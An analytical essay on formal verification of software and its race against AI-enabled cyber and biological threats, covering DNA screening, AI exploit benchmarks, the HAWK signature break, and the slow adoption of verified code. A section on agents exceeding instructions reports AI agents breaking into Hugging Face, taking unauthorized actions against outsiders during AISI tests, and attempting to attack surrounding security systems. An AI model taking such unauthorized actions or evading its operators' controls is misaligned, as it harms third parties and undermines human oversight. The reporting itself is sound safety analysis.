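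The theorem covers every value of the birth and death rates that meets its assumptions, so nobody has to measure them exactly to trust it. But it assumes the department can add any quantity of animals, even 2.7 deer. If the department misses the balance by a fraction of an animal, both populations in the equations cycle around it and fall below a minimum set right at the balance. Real forests also have droughts and diseases, which the equations leave out. Engineers built most of a train's parts and can test them, so equations for a train should be much more accurate.

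The strongest demonstration on a real vehicle avoided this problem because its proofs covered only software that attackers might try to take over, so nobody had to model physical conditions such as the weather. It came from HACMS, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that ARIA cites. In that program, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a helicopter that carries people.

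### A DNA synthesizer

A DNA synthesizer poses a software problem that people can largely solve and a biological one that they can't. SecureDNA, a free screening system, illustrates both. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes how it compares short pieces of each order with a database of known hazards and predicted variants of them. Encryption hides the order from the database and the database from the customer. After each check, the synthesizer receives a signed and dated statement that SecureDNA screened the order against a particular version of the database.

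SecureDNA's encryption came with rigorous proofs, but Sherman and colleagues found a weakness in the protocols around it. They had to reconstruct those protocols partly from source code because the written descriptions were too vague. One step was supposed to confirm both sides' identities but confirmed only one. They designed and verified a replacement, which SecureDNA adopted in its next version. Formal verification helped protect against a biological threat here because the flaw was in a protocol.

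| Claim about the synthesizer | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|
| No file, message or login makes the software skip screening | Yes, given a model of the processor and its connections |
| The software finds every match with the list | Yes |
| Only a valid, signed exemption unlocks a restricted sequence | Yes, if the encryption holds and nobody steals the signing key |
| Nobody can open the machine and replace its controls | Only relative to a model of physical tampering |
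| The list contains every harmful sequence | No |
| No permitted sequence is harmful | No |

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that unless the hardware itself enforces screening, the owner of a synthesizer can opt out, and no software can prevent it.

The last two rows depend on biology. In a test on 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) from real orders, SecureDNA denied 0.41% of the genes, all of them closely related to a listed hazard. This is good evidence that it rarely blocks orders from harmless customers, but the test did not measure how many dangerous sequences would get through, particularly new ones.

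Omohundro's list of permitted sequences would forbid any sequence not on it. But there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 100 bases, and researchers order new ones because nobody has studied them yet, so a board would have to judge each new request. The machine could then prove that the board had signed, but the judgment that the sequence is harmless would still be an expert opinion.

AI widens this gap because it can design sequences that don't resemble anything on a screening list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that people can use biological AI tools to evade screening, and describes Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, an early method for watermarking AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. A synthesis company could use the watermark to recognize designs from a cooperating developer, but an unmarked design could come from nature, a person or a tool whose developer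 doesn't cooperate.

A verified synthesizer also protects only the orders that go through it. On November 5, 2026, the US government required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and synthesizers from approved suppliers, which must check customers and screen orders (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, "The United States introduces new rules on synthetic DNA"). The rules take effect in stages over 340 days and do not cover synthesizers already in use. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science.

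Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses parallel screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the American market could push foreign suppliers to screen. Still, the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are modest, given that an attacker can choose the supplier with the weakest screening. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, hope that by then more than 80% of suppliers will screen orders and customers, and that 90% will correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

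### The digital steps of a biological attack

Verification can therefore come early enough to stop many hackers and still do little against a biological attack. How much today's AI adds to the biological danger is a separate question, but whatever the answer, proofs can help only where an attacker has to get past a computer:

- **Ordering DNA.** Verified software could make screening impossible to skip remotely and exemptions impossible to forge without a stolen key.
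- **Stealing information.** Verified servers could protect unpublished research on pathogens, the hazard database and restricted biological AI models.
- **Taking over equipment.** Verified controllers could keep outsiders from operating a laboratory's synthesizers and robots over a network.
- **Covering tracks.** Verified record-keeping could stop an intruder from deleting an order or altering the result of its screening.

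Some of this work may soon have official backing in the United States, where a bipartisan bill would direct the government's cybersecurity agency to strengthen the defenses of biotechnology companies, biological manufacturing and genomic data (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*).

None of these measures stops a trained insider with legitimate access, or someone who obtains a pathogen from nature. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, whom 王 quotes, notes that people can also modify existing DNA instead of ordering DNA made from scratch. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak whatever its source.

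## Which dangerous capabilities have already arrived

A dangerous capability usually appears first in a laboratory, where a developer or an outside tester measures it. Later many people can use it, and somebody may cause harm with it. The threat date depends mostly on when many people can use the capability, because attackers can exploit it from then on, even if nobody has caught them.

A capability can also be more or less available, depending on how the developer releases the model. A company that sells access to a model can train it to refuse harmful requests, watch how people use it and ban accounts. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

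### Break-ins that AI mostly ran itself

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attacks on about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. The attackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses.

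Claude also sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its claims. They relied mostly on ordinary security tools that anyone can download. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI could do much of a hacking team's routine work in 2025, but weak evidence that it could defeat strong defenses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes similar attacks by spies, criminals and individuals between December 2025 and August 2026. One Russian operation targeted more than 20 organizations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products began to recognize it. A suspected affiliate of a criminal group broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models,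 and none involved its stronger Mythos models. Anthropic can see only what people do with its own products.

Many of these break-ins relied on stolen passwords or deceptive messages. A proof that a program never crashes would not have stopped them.

### From finding a flaw to exploiting it

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, the model had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Opus 4.6 was still poor at turning flaws into working attacks, but Claude Mythos Preview was much better at it. When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it gave access only to selected defenders, such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

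*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how Mythos Preview did on three tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In the second, they had two hours to exploit each of 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software, with some defenses switched off. In the third, they tried to steal simulated money from 12 cryptocurrency programs whose flaws had become public after the models' training data ended.

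OpenAI's next major model went further. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

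In tests led by experts, GPT-6 Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into complete attacks. In a test meant to cover known flaws in V8, it also found and exploited two unknown ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has independently confirmed much of this. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It has stronger defenses than AISI's earlier, weakly defended ranges and, unlike them, no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public should not be able to get the same results from the released versions.

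*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, so even a lone attacker who had the model without its safeguards could afford to use it.

| Test | Comparison | Newer model |
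|---|---|---|
| Full control of V8 from 41 known flaws | 0 (every other model in the same set-up) | 21 (Mythos Preview) |
| Exploits for 898 known flaws | 15 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 157 (Mythos Preview) |
| Simulated theft from 12 cryptocurrency programs | $20 million (next-best model) | $35 million (Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy | No successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 runs (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any rated Elite.

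AISI also measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The difference is large over a year:

**growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)**

With a doubling time of 8 months, the tasks AI can complete become 2.8 times as long in a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, they become 5.9 times as long. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat both trends. They did so well on the longest tasks, which take experts up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

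### The attack on HAWK

In July 2026, Mythos Preview and one researcher found a weakness in HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. HAWK's designers had proposed it as a US standard to resist quantum computers, and experts had reviewed it for two years. The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 to run, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

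The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. At half strength, a scheme that was supposed to take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

Even a program proven to implement HAWK perfectly would be open to this attack, because the weakness was in the scheme itself. Proofs about encryption software usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve. As AI gets better at mathematics, it may write more of these proofs and also refute some of the assumptions behind them.

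### How soon anyone can use the same ability

On April 30, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on AISI's tests and already generally available. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5's score on AISI's expert-level tasks was within the margin of error of Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In later AISI tests, an updated Mythos Preview did better on a longer attack, completing a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5.

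OpenAI could still block harmful requests to GPT-5.5, so the arrival of similar open-weight models matters more. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives a July estimate that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges. Anthropic's model dates from June 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights about five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

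Moonshot tried to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. That lowered its score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous version had scored 33%, so general progress added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

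If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, they will reach the level of GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, counting from OpenAI's September announcement. Defenders have until roughly then to secure systems that only a model of that level can break. After that, anyone will be able to attack those systems without being restricted by a company's safeguards.

### Biology

The evidence is more mixed for biology. OpenAI's o3 was publicly available when it matched expert virologists on written problems in 2025. But a trial of 153 novices by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave no significant help in a real laboratory.

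This trial is good evidence that the models of the time did not make laboratory work easy for beginners, but it can't rule out a modest effect. Suppose the trial had two groups of about 76 people and AI raised the success rate from 10% to 15%. About 8 people would succeed in one group and 11 or 12 in the other, a difference that often arises by chance. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who may know which advice to ignore, or the much stronger models that came out in 2026.

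Developers have to make decisions before such trials are complete. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with existing weapons, and Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The higher one covers new weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

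Treating the lower threshold as reached is a precaution. It does not show that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, so it is consistent with the trial, which tested older models. People have at least tried to misuse AI in this area. Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

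To escape human control, an AI would need the ability to act alone for long periods and a tendency to do things its operators had not authorized. AI's ability to act alone is growing quickly. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is about a sevenfold increase per year. But in October 2026 OpenAI's agents, working without human help, failed at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so AI research still needs people.

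In July 2026, AI agents also took unauthorized actions against real targets. Agents that OpenAI was testing on the set of 898 flaws broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a timeline by Willison, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

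A week later, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorized actions on the internet against real people and organizations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI traced 17 of them to Claude Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls.

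The people running these tests kept control of the models, so the incidents fall far short of a permanent escape. But the incidents affected outsiders, even though the operators had designed the tests to be safe.

OpenAI judges that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough to release it. In a simulated version of the test behind the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but a model may behave differently in situations its developers did not think to test. OpenAI warns that its monitoring cannot replace a well-behaved model.

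The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked provable mechanisms for preventing specific dangerous AI actions ninth among priorities for AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter attacks on AI systems first.

### Threats and proofs side by side

The table compares each threat with the closest achievement in verification. "Safeguards" means that a company can still refuse requests and ban users.

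| Threat | First shown in tests | Available to many | Real harm | Matching verification milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI runs most of a break-in with ordinary tools | By September 2025 | By September 2025 | September 2025 | None for stolen passwords and deceptive messages |
| AI finds serious flaws in open-source libraries | February 2026 | February 2026 | Unclear | October 2026: no-crash proofs for parts of 123 libraries |
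| AI hacks at the level of Claude's Mythos models | April 2026 | April 2026 with safeguards, November 2026 with open weights | None in Anthropic's cases up to August 2026 | None for a whole browser or a major operating system |
| AI breaks into a better-defended network alone | November 2026 | November 2026 with safeguards | None publicly known | None for a whole network |
| AI weakens a proposed encryption standard | July 2026 | Unclear | None, as HAWK was not in use | 2026: proofs for Signal, which assume that the underlying mathematics is secure |
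| AI gives expert written advice on virology | 2025 | 2025 | None publicly known | 2025: a verified login protocol for DNA screening |
| AI helps create new biological weapons | Not reached, by Anthropic's assessment in November 2026 | – | None publicly known | None, because nobody can model the effects on the body |
| AI agents attack outsiders without permission | July 2026 | Unclear | July 2026 | 2026: isolation of programs on a small teaching kernel |

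The second row is the closest match because both dates concern flaws in open-source libraries. The attack capability arrived about eight and a half months before the proofs. In May, when Cheng and colleagues published Mythos Preview's results, Tan's system was still doing poorly on a real cryptography library, though Tan's is a student project with much less money than Anthropic's.

Most of the dates in the last column also do not show when people became protected. The no-crash proofs apply to programs compiled for a type of processor that most people do not use. The Signal proofs are closer to real protection because they cover the unmodified machine code, so phones that run that version already have the proved code without installing anything.

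### Whether bug-finding helps defenders or attackers

Until verified software is widespread, defenders have to find and fix flaws one at a time, and AI has made them much faster. According to Galois, Mozilla used Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. AI can also find flaws that older methods miss. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found serious flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in well-tested programs, some of which fuzzers had tested for years.

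HAWK is an even better case for defenders. Mythos Preview found the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme, so its designers could withdraw it without having to replace it on millions of computers.

Galois reads the Firefox figures as a warning, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, defenders fix 90, and an attacker's AI has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten. The chance that it finds at least one is

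**1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%**

Defenders would have to fix 99 of the flaws to bring this down to 20%. The calculation assumes that the attacker's AI finds flaws independently of the defenders'. If the attacker has a slightly weaker model that finds only flaws the defenders' model has already found, the attacker's chance could be close to zero. Early access is therefore very valuable to defenders, as long as they can repair everything the model finds before attackers have a similar one.

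Fixing all the software flaws that AI finds is difficult because many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers. Anthropic (2026) pays outside security firms to check what Claude finds before reporting it, and notes that maintainers are receiving more reports. In November 2026, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws after discovering that many were duplicates, which leave maintainers less time for repairs.

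Publishing a patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was while everyone who has not installed the patch remains exposed. In the V8 test, Mythos Preview received the vulnerable version and the patch for each flaw, and built complete exploits for about half. Criminals in Anthropic's September report were already rushing to attack systems that did not yet have recent patches.

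Safeguards can slow defenders too. OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate security work, and it initially limited the model's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Willison argues that the Hugging Face incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for trusted defenders reduce this problem, but only for those who apply and are approved.

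AI bug-finding probably helps defenders most with new designs, such as HAWK, and with self-updating software, such as Firefox. It probably helps attackers more against equipment whose owners rarely install patches. Attackers already target such equipment. According to Galois, attackers used Claude and GPT models in 2026 to try to break into the water system of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people.

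## Why available verification tools are slow to reach critical infrastructure

Owners who rarely install patches will probably be slow to install verified software too. Even willing users can take years to adopt it, as the table shows for several verified components.

| Verified component | Result | First use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption algorithm from HACL*, in Firefox | 2017 | 2017 | Less than 1 |
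| Software that reads network messages, in Microsoft's cloud | 2019 | 2021 | 2 |
| HACL* hash functions, in Python | 2017 | 2022 or later | At least 5 |
| seL4, on a helicopter | 2009 | 2015, in a test flight | 6 |
| DARPA's HACMS methods, on the MQ-9 drone | 2017 | Pilot project announced in 2025 | At least 8 |

### Getting proofs into Firefox

HACL* came out of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research began in 2016 with Carnegie Mellon University and the French institute INRIA to build verified replacements for the software that secures web connections. In September 2017, Mozilla (2017) announced that HACL*'s version of Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, was now in a test version of Firefox.

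A proof was only one of Mozilla's conditions. *Shipping (some) HACL*, a 2018 account by an engineer who worked on the integration, lists the others. The new code had to be at least as fast as the old, reviewers had to be able to read and change it, and it had to run on every system that Mozilla's encryption library supports or have a fallback. Reviewers disliked the first C code that HACL*'s tools generated, so the researchers improved the generator. The code also had problems on less common systems such as BSD and Solaris. Mozilla's build system had to recheck the proofs after every change.

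HACL* met the speed condition easily, but other verified code did not. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) describes the team's work on AES-GCM, the encryption method behind more than 91% of secure web traffic. The team's first verified assembly version was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. To catch up, the researchers verified OpenSSL's own code, which was so intricate that one of them spent two days convinced it contained a mistake before proving that it did not.

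Mozilla could copy a few files for one algorithm from HACL*, a verified cryptographic library, without adopting the rest. By 2025 it had taken about 17 algorithms this way. Python adopted much of HACL* after a security flaw came to light in 2022, but its developers needed the code to handle running out of memory. HACL* had not fully modeled that case, so supporting it required changes to both the code and the proofs.

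### Replacing a whole program

Project Everest had less success with miTLS, a much larger program that implements TLS, the protocol for secure web connections. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that developers would have to rewrite their applications to switch from OpenSSL to miTLS, because programs call the two through different sets of functions.

Microsoft did use a version of miTLS from around 2018 in its software for QUIC, a newer internet protocol. It switched to Schannel, the usual Windows library, once Schannel supported the latest version of TLS. The researchers never finished the proof for the handshake, the part Microsoft was using, so the switch is weaker evidence against verified software than it looks. Their work also exposed flaws in the draft of the new TLS standard, which its designers fixed before publication, so everyone who uses the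 standard benefits, whether or not they run miTLS.

CompCert, a verified compiler, is used mainly in a few safety-critical fields. The programs it produces can be slower because it leaves out optimizations that nobody has verified.

Verified parsers reached users faster. A parser is the part of a program that reads incoming data. In 2019 the Everest researchers and a Microsoft security team studied past vulnerabilities to find where verified parsers would help most. They chose the software that handles network messages in Microsoft's cloud. The product engineers would accept at most a 2% loss of speed. Much of the old code had no specification, so the researchers worked out the format of more than a hundred kinds of messages by reading the code and comparing old and new versions on the same inputs.

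The new parsers have checked the headers of every message on that network since 2021. Engineers maintain about 5,000 lines of specification, from which a tool generates 30,000 lines of verified C. The tool is part of the standard Windows build system, so engineers who change a message format do not have to write a proof.

Amazon also verifies designs for its own cloud. According to the cyber resilience essay, Amazon's engineers found that verification helped them think more clearly and made them confident enough to try optimizations they would otherwise have thought too risky. Microsoft and Amazon each paid for the work, ran the resulting systems and kept much of the benefit, whereas using miTLS required outside developers to rewrite their programs.

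### What HACMS proved

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) tested whether verified software could protect real vehicles. Its aircraft project cost $18 million and lasted four and a half years, according to Computerworld. The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

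Each aircraft had a flight computer, which controlled its movement, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground. The researchers put seL4 on the mission computer and split the computer into two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, and the other ran the camera software on ordinary Linux. Fisher, in *DARPA’s HACMS Program*, lists what they proved about the whole system:

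- The critical code has no memory errors.
- The aircraft rejects malformed messages and messages from unauthorized senders.
- The aircraft acts on the authorized messages it receives.

The team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). On the helicopter, they replaced only the critical functions and isolated less important software, an approach Fisher compares to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the helicopter's flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. They accepted this because outsiders could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. They also had not verified most of the tool that assembled the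 final software.

Their threat model also had limits. They could not guarantee that commands would arrive, because an attacker can always jam a radio link. They assumed that an authorized operator may give any order, including one that crashes the aircraft, so someone who stole an operator's identity could give the same orders.

Professional hackers attacked the aircraft at the start of the program and after each of its three 18-month phases. They had the source code and design documents and attended design meetings. At the start, they easily took control of both aircraft by radio. After the changes, they failed to break into the helicopter in the six weeks they were given.

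The researchers then let them into the camera partition, where they could run any program they liked with full administrator rights. They still could not get out of the partition or disrupt the flight. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots on board, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, to attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reported that they also failed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how attackers broke into an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it back to their own base.

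These tests are strong evidence because the hackers knew the design and started inside the system. However, none of them had a model like GPT-6 Astra. Such a model could not break a correct proof, but it would search the unverified parts of the system much more thoroughly.

### Nine years later

The program ended in April 2017. DARPA has since used the program's methods on satellites and self-driving trucks, and *Provable Security* (Shull, 2026) counts more than 20 cases in which DARPA's formal methods technology moved into military acquisition programs. But *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, September 2025) called the Army's successes with DARPA "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services".

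Fisher, who founded HACMS, was a deputy office director at DARPA when Breaking Defense's *DARPA aims to make defense firms ‘much, much harder’ to hack* (2025) quoted her comparing defense companies to people who know how to lock their doors and choose not to.

The Air Force agreed in 2025 to use formal methods on the MQ-9 Reaper drone, in the first of several pilot projects due to run until 2028. It chose the MQ-9 partly because the program had low technical and cultural barriers. Success would therefore be weak evidence that formal methods can be adopted in programs where engineers are less willing to use them or the software is harder to change.

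Progress is slow even at the company that led the aircraft work. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its existing software for coordinating several drones on seL4 without changing the software's code. That is useful, but the test took place in a simulation connected to real hardware.

Shull, a Pentagon software official, gives four reasons why formal methods have been hard to spread:

- Few people in government or industry have the skills.
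- Verification specialists, their tools and the ordinary development team are difficult to coordinate.
- Managers wrongly assume that the cost and delay will be prohibitive.
- No clear policy rewards adoption.

Managers have some reason to be cautious. DARPA itself acknowledges that verification tools are less polished than ordinary ones and take a long time to learn. It argues that long-term savings make up for this, but the company that pays at the start may not receive them.

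### Who pays and who benefits

The US government pays a contractor to develop a weapon and then buys copies at a price that gives the contractor a modest profit. Richards explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that a contractor therefore recovers an investment in better methods only during development, not over the decades the weapon is in service.

Suppose verification adds $3 million to development costs, saves the contractor $1 million in testing and saves the government $20 million in later repairs. The country gains $18 million, but the contractor loses $2 million. The government could cover that loss if it knew how large the savings would be, but it can't observe the cost of a repair that nobody had to make. Richards, who managed research at DARPA, notes that a flaw costs 300 to 1,000 times as much to fix in the field as at the start of a design, but any particular flaw might have been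 cheap to fix even then.

This helps to explain which methods contractors have adopted. For example, they use formal tools to generate test cases because they can count the hours of labor saved, whereas proofs of security mostly prevent losses that nobody can measure.

Open-source software has a free-rider problem, because everyone benefits from a proof whether or not they helped pay for it. Suppose a proof would save each of the 10,000 companies that use a library $500 in expected losses. The proof would be worth $5 million in total, but no company would pay $1 million for it alone. If AI lowered the cost to $10,000, that would still be 20 times what any one company gains, though a single large user or a grant could easily cover it. The maintainers would still have to review the new code and keep its proofs up to date, often without pay.

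Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod describe a similar problem for commercial software. Vendors gain from releasing products quickly, while most of the risk falls on users and society. Customers usually cannot buy a safer version, and when one exists, organizations often won't pay more for it.

### Which delays AI can shorten

AI helps most where verification used to require rewriting the code. HACMS researchers replaced four-fifths of the quadcopter's code, whereas the 2026 proofs for Signal cover machine code that people already run. Proving something about existing code doesn't change the code's speed, functions or build system, so most of Mozilla's conditions no longer matter. If the proof exposes a bug, though, users still have to install the repaired version.

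Even the source code for old equipment may be missing. Mills and colleagues describe DARPA tools that help engineers maintain programs when only the machine code survives. Proofs about machine code would also suit such programs.

AI could also take over much of the upkeep. Project Everest relies on an automated solver to prove more than 600,000 statements, and renaming a variable can make the solver fail on a statement it used to prove. If one statement in 100,000 failed at random, a complete build would have about six failures. Keeping the rate lower than that took the team a great deal of work. Moving HACL* to a newer version of its programming language took nearly a year.

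Repairing a broken proof is a good task for AI, because the proof checker can confirm the repair and the old proof is a useful guide. But the large AI proofs of autumn 2026 mostly cover fixed versions of programs, so they are weak evidence that AI can keep proofs working through years of updates.

Security auditors still find complete guarantees impractical for most of their customers. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (November 2026) reported that AI is making formal methods more common in audits, but that an audit of a few weeks can rarely prove anything about the whole deployed system. The code is often new and changing, its specification may be incomplete, and it may pass through several unverified compilers before it runs. The company uses formal methods mainly to find bugs and to decide what its auditors should examine by hand.

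Another way to shorten the delay is to leave old equipment alone and put verified software in front of it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple proposes a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran on dedicated wires now use the internet. One firewall design could protect many kinds of old controllers, so engineers would not need a separate proof for each. The firewall would not stop an attacker who sends valid commands with a stolen password, and someone would still have to install it at every site.

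### Equipment that cannot stop

Operators of water plants and power stations can be extremely cautious even about critical patches, because an update that fails may interrupt the supply. Many can install software only during a planned shutdown, and some need a regulator or the equipment's maker to approve the change first. If approvals come at random times between shutdowns, then:

**average wait = approval time + half the time between shutdowns**

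A finished, verified update can wait at most the approval time plus the full interval between shutdowns. The table shows the wait if approval takes 12 months and the plant shuts down every 24 months.

| Change | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 36 months |
| AI produces the proof instantly | 24 months | 36 months |
| Approval takes 2 months | 14 months | 26 months |
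| A backup controller allows updates without a shutdown | 12 months | 12 months |
| Faster approval and a backup controller | 2 months | 2 months |

Producing proofs faster does not shorten this wait, which begins after the proof is finished. Proofs could shorten approval, however, if regulators accepted them in place of some tests. Richards recommends revising certification rules to recognize this kind of evidence, and DARPA has funded a program to automate its assessment. A backup controller costs money, but it also helps with every later update, including ordinary patches.

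A plant's operators would wait just as long to install an unverified patch as a verified update, but the plant should need fewer urgent patches after the verified one. That matters most to the owners who find updates hardest, though they have to install one more slow update first.

### Rules that push adoption

The US Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the Pentagon to write a strategy for moving DARPA's formal methods into production across the department. In May 2026, officials were still asking for comments and had not made final decisions. Shull's draft would let a program start with modest requirements and add stronger ones later. It describes five levels that the government could write into a contract:

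1. An automatically extracted description of how the system's parts fit together.
2. A description of every valid input at each of the system's interfaces.
3. A certificate that the software has no memory errors.
4. Models of the system and proofs of particular properties.
5. A full specification, with proofs of security against defined threats.

Shull thinks many programs could benefit from the lighter levels. This approach would address the lack of clear policy and give contractors something definite to price. It must also fit the Pentagon's newer software rules, which more than 80 programs follow. Those rules require working software at least once a year, and a contractor whose proofs take two years to repair could not meet that schedule.

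Guidance on memory-safe languages, such as Rust, reaches more developers. The Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy recommended these languages, and the Project Everest Team names Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Linux and Mozilla among those investing in Rust. Microsoft writes new algorithms in Rust for the encryption library used in Windows and Azure, then verifies them.

But a recommendation about new code does little for equipment already in use. If an organization replaced 5% of the C code it had left each year, 60% of the original would remain after ten years. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod consider wholesale replacement infeasible because so much old software is in service. DARPA is funding research into translating C into Rust automatically, which could speed up the rewriting but not the approval or the shutdown.

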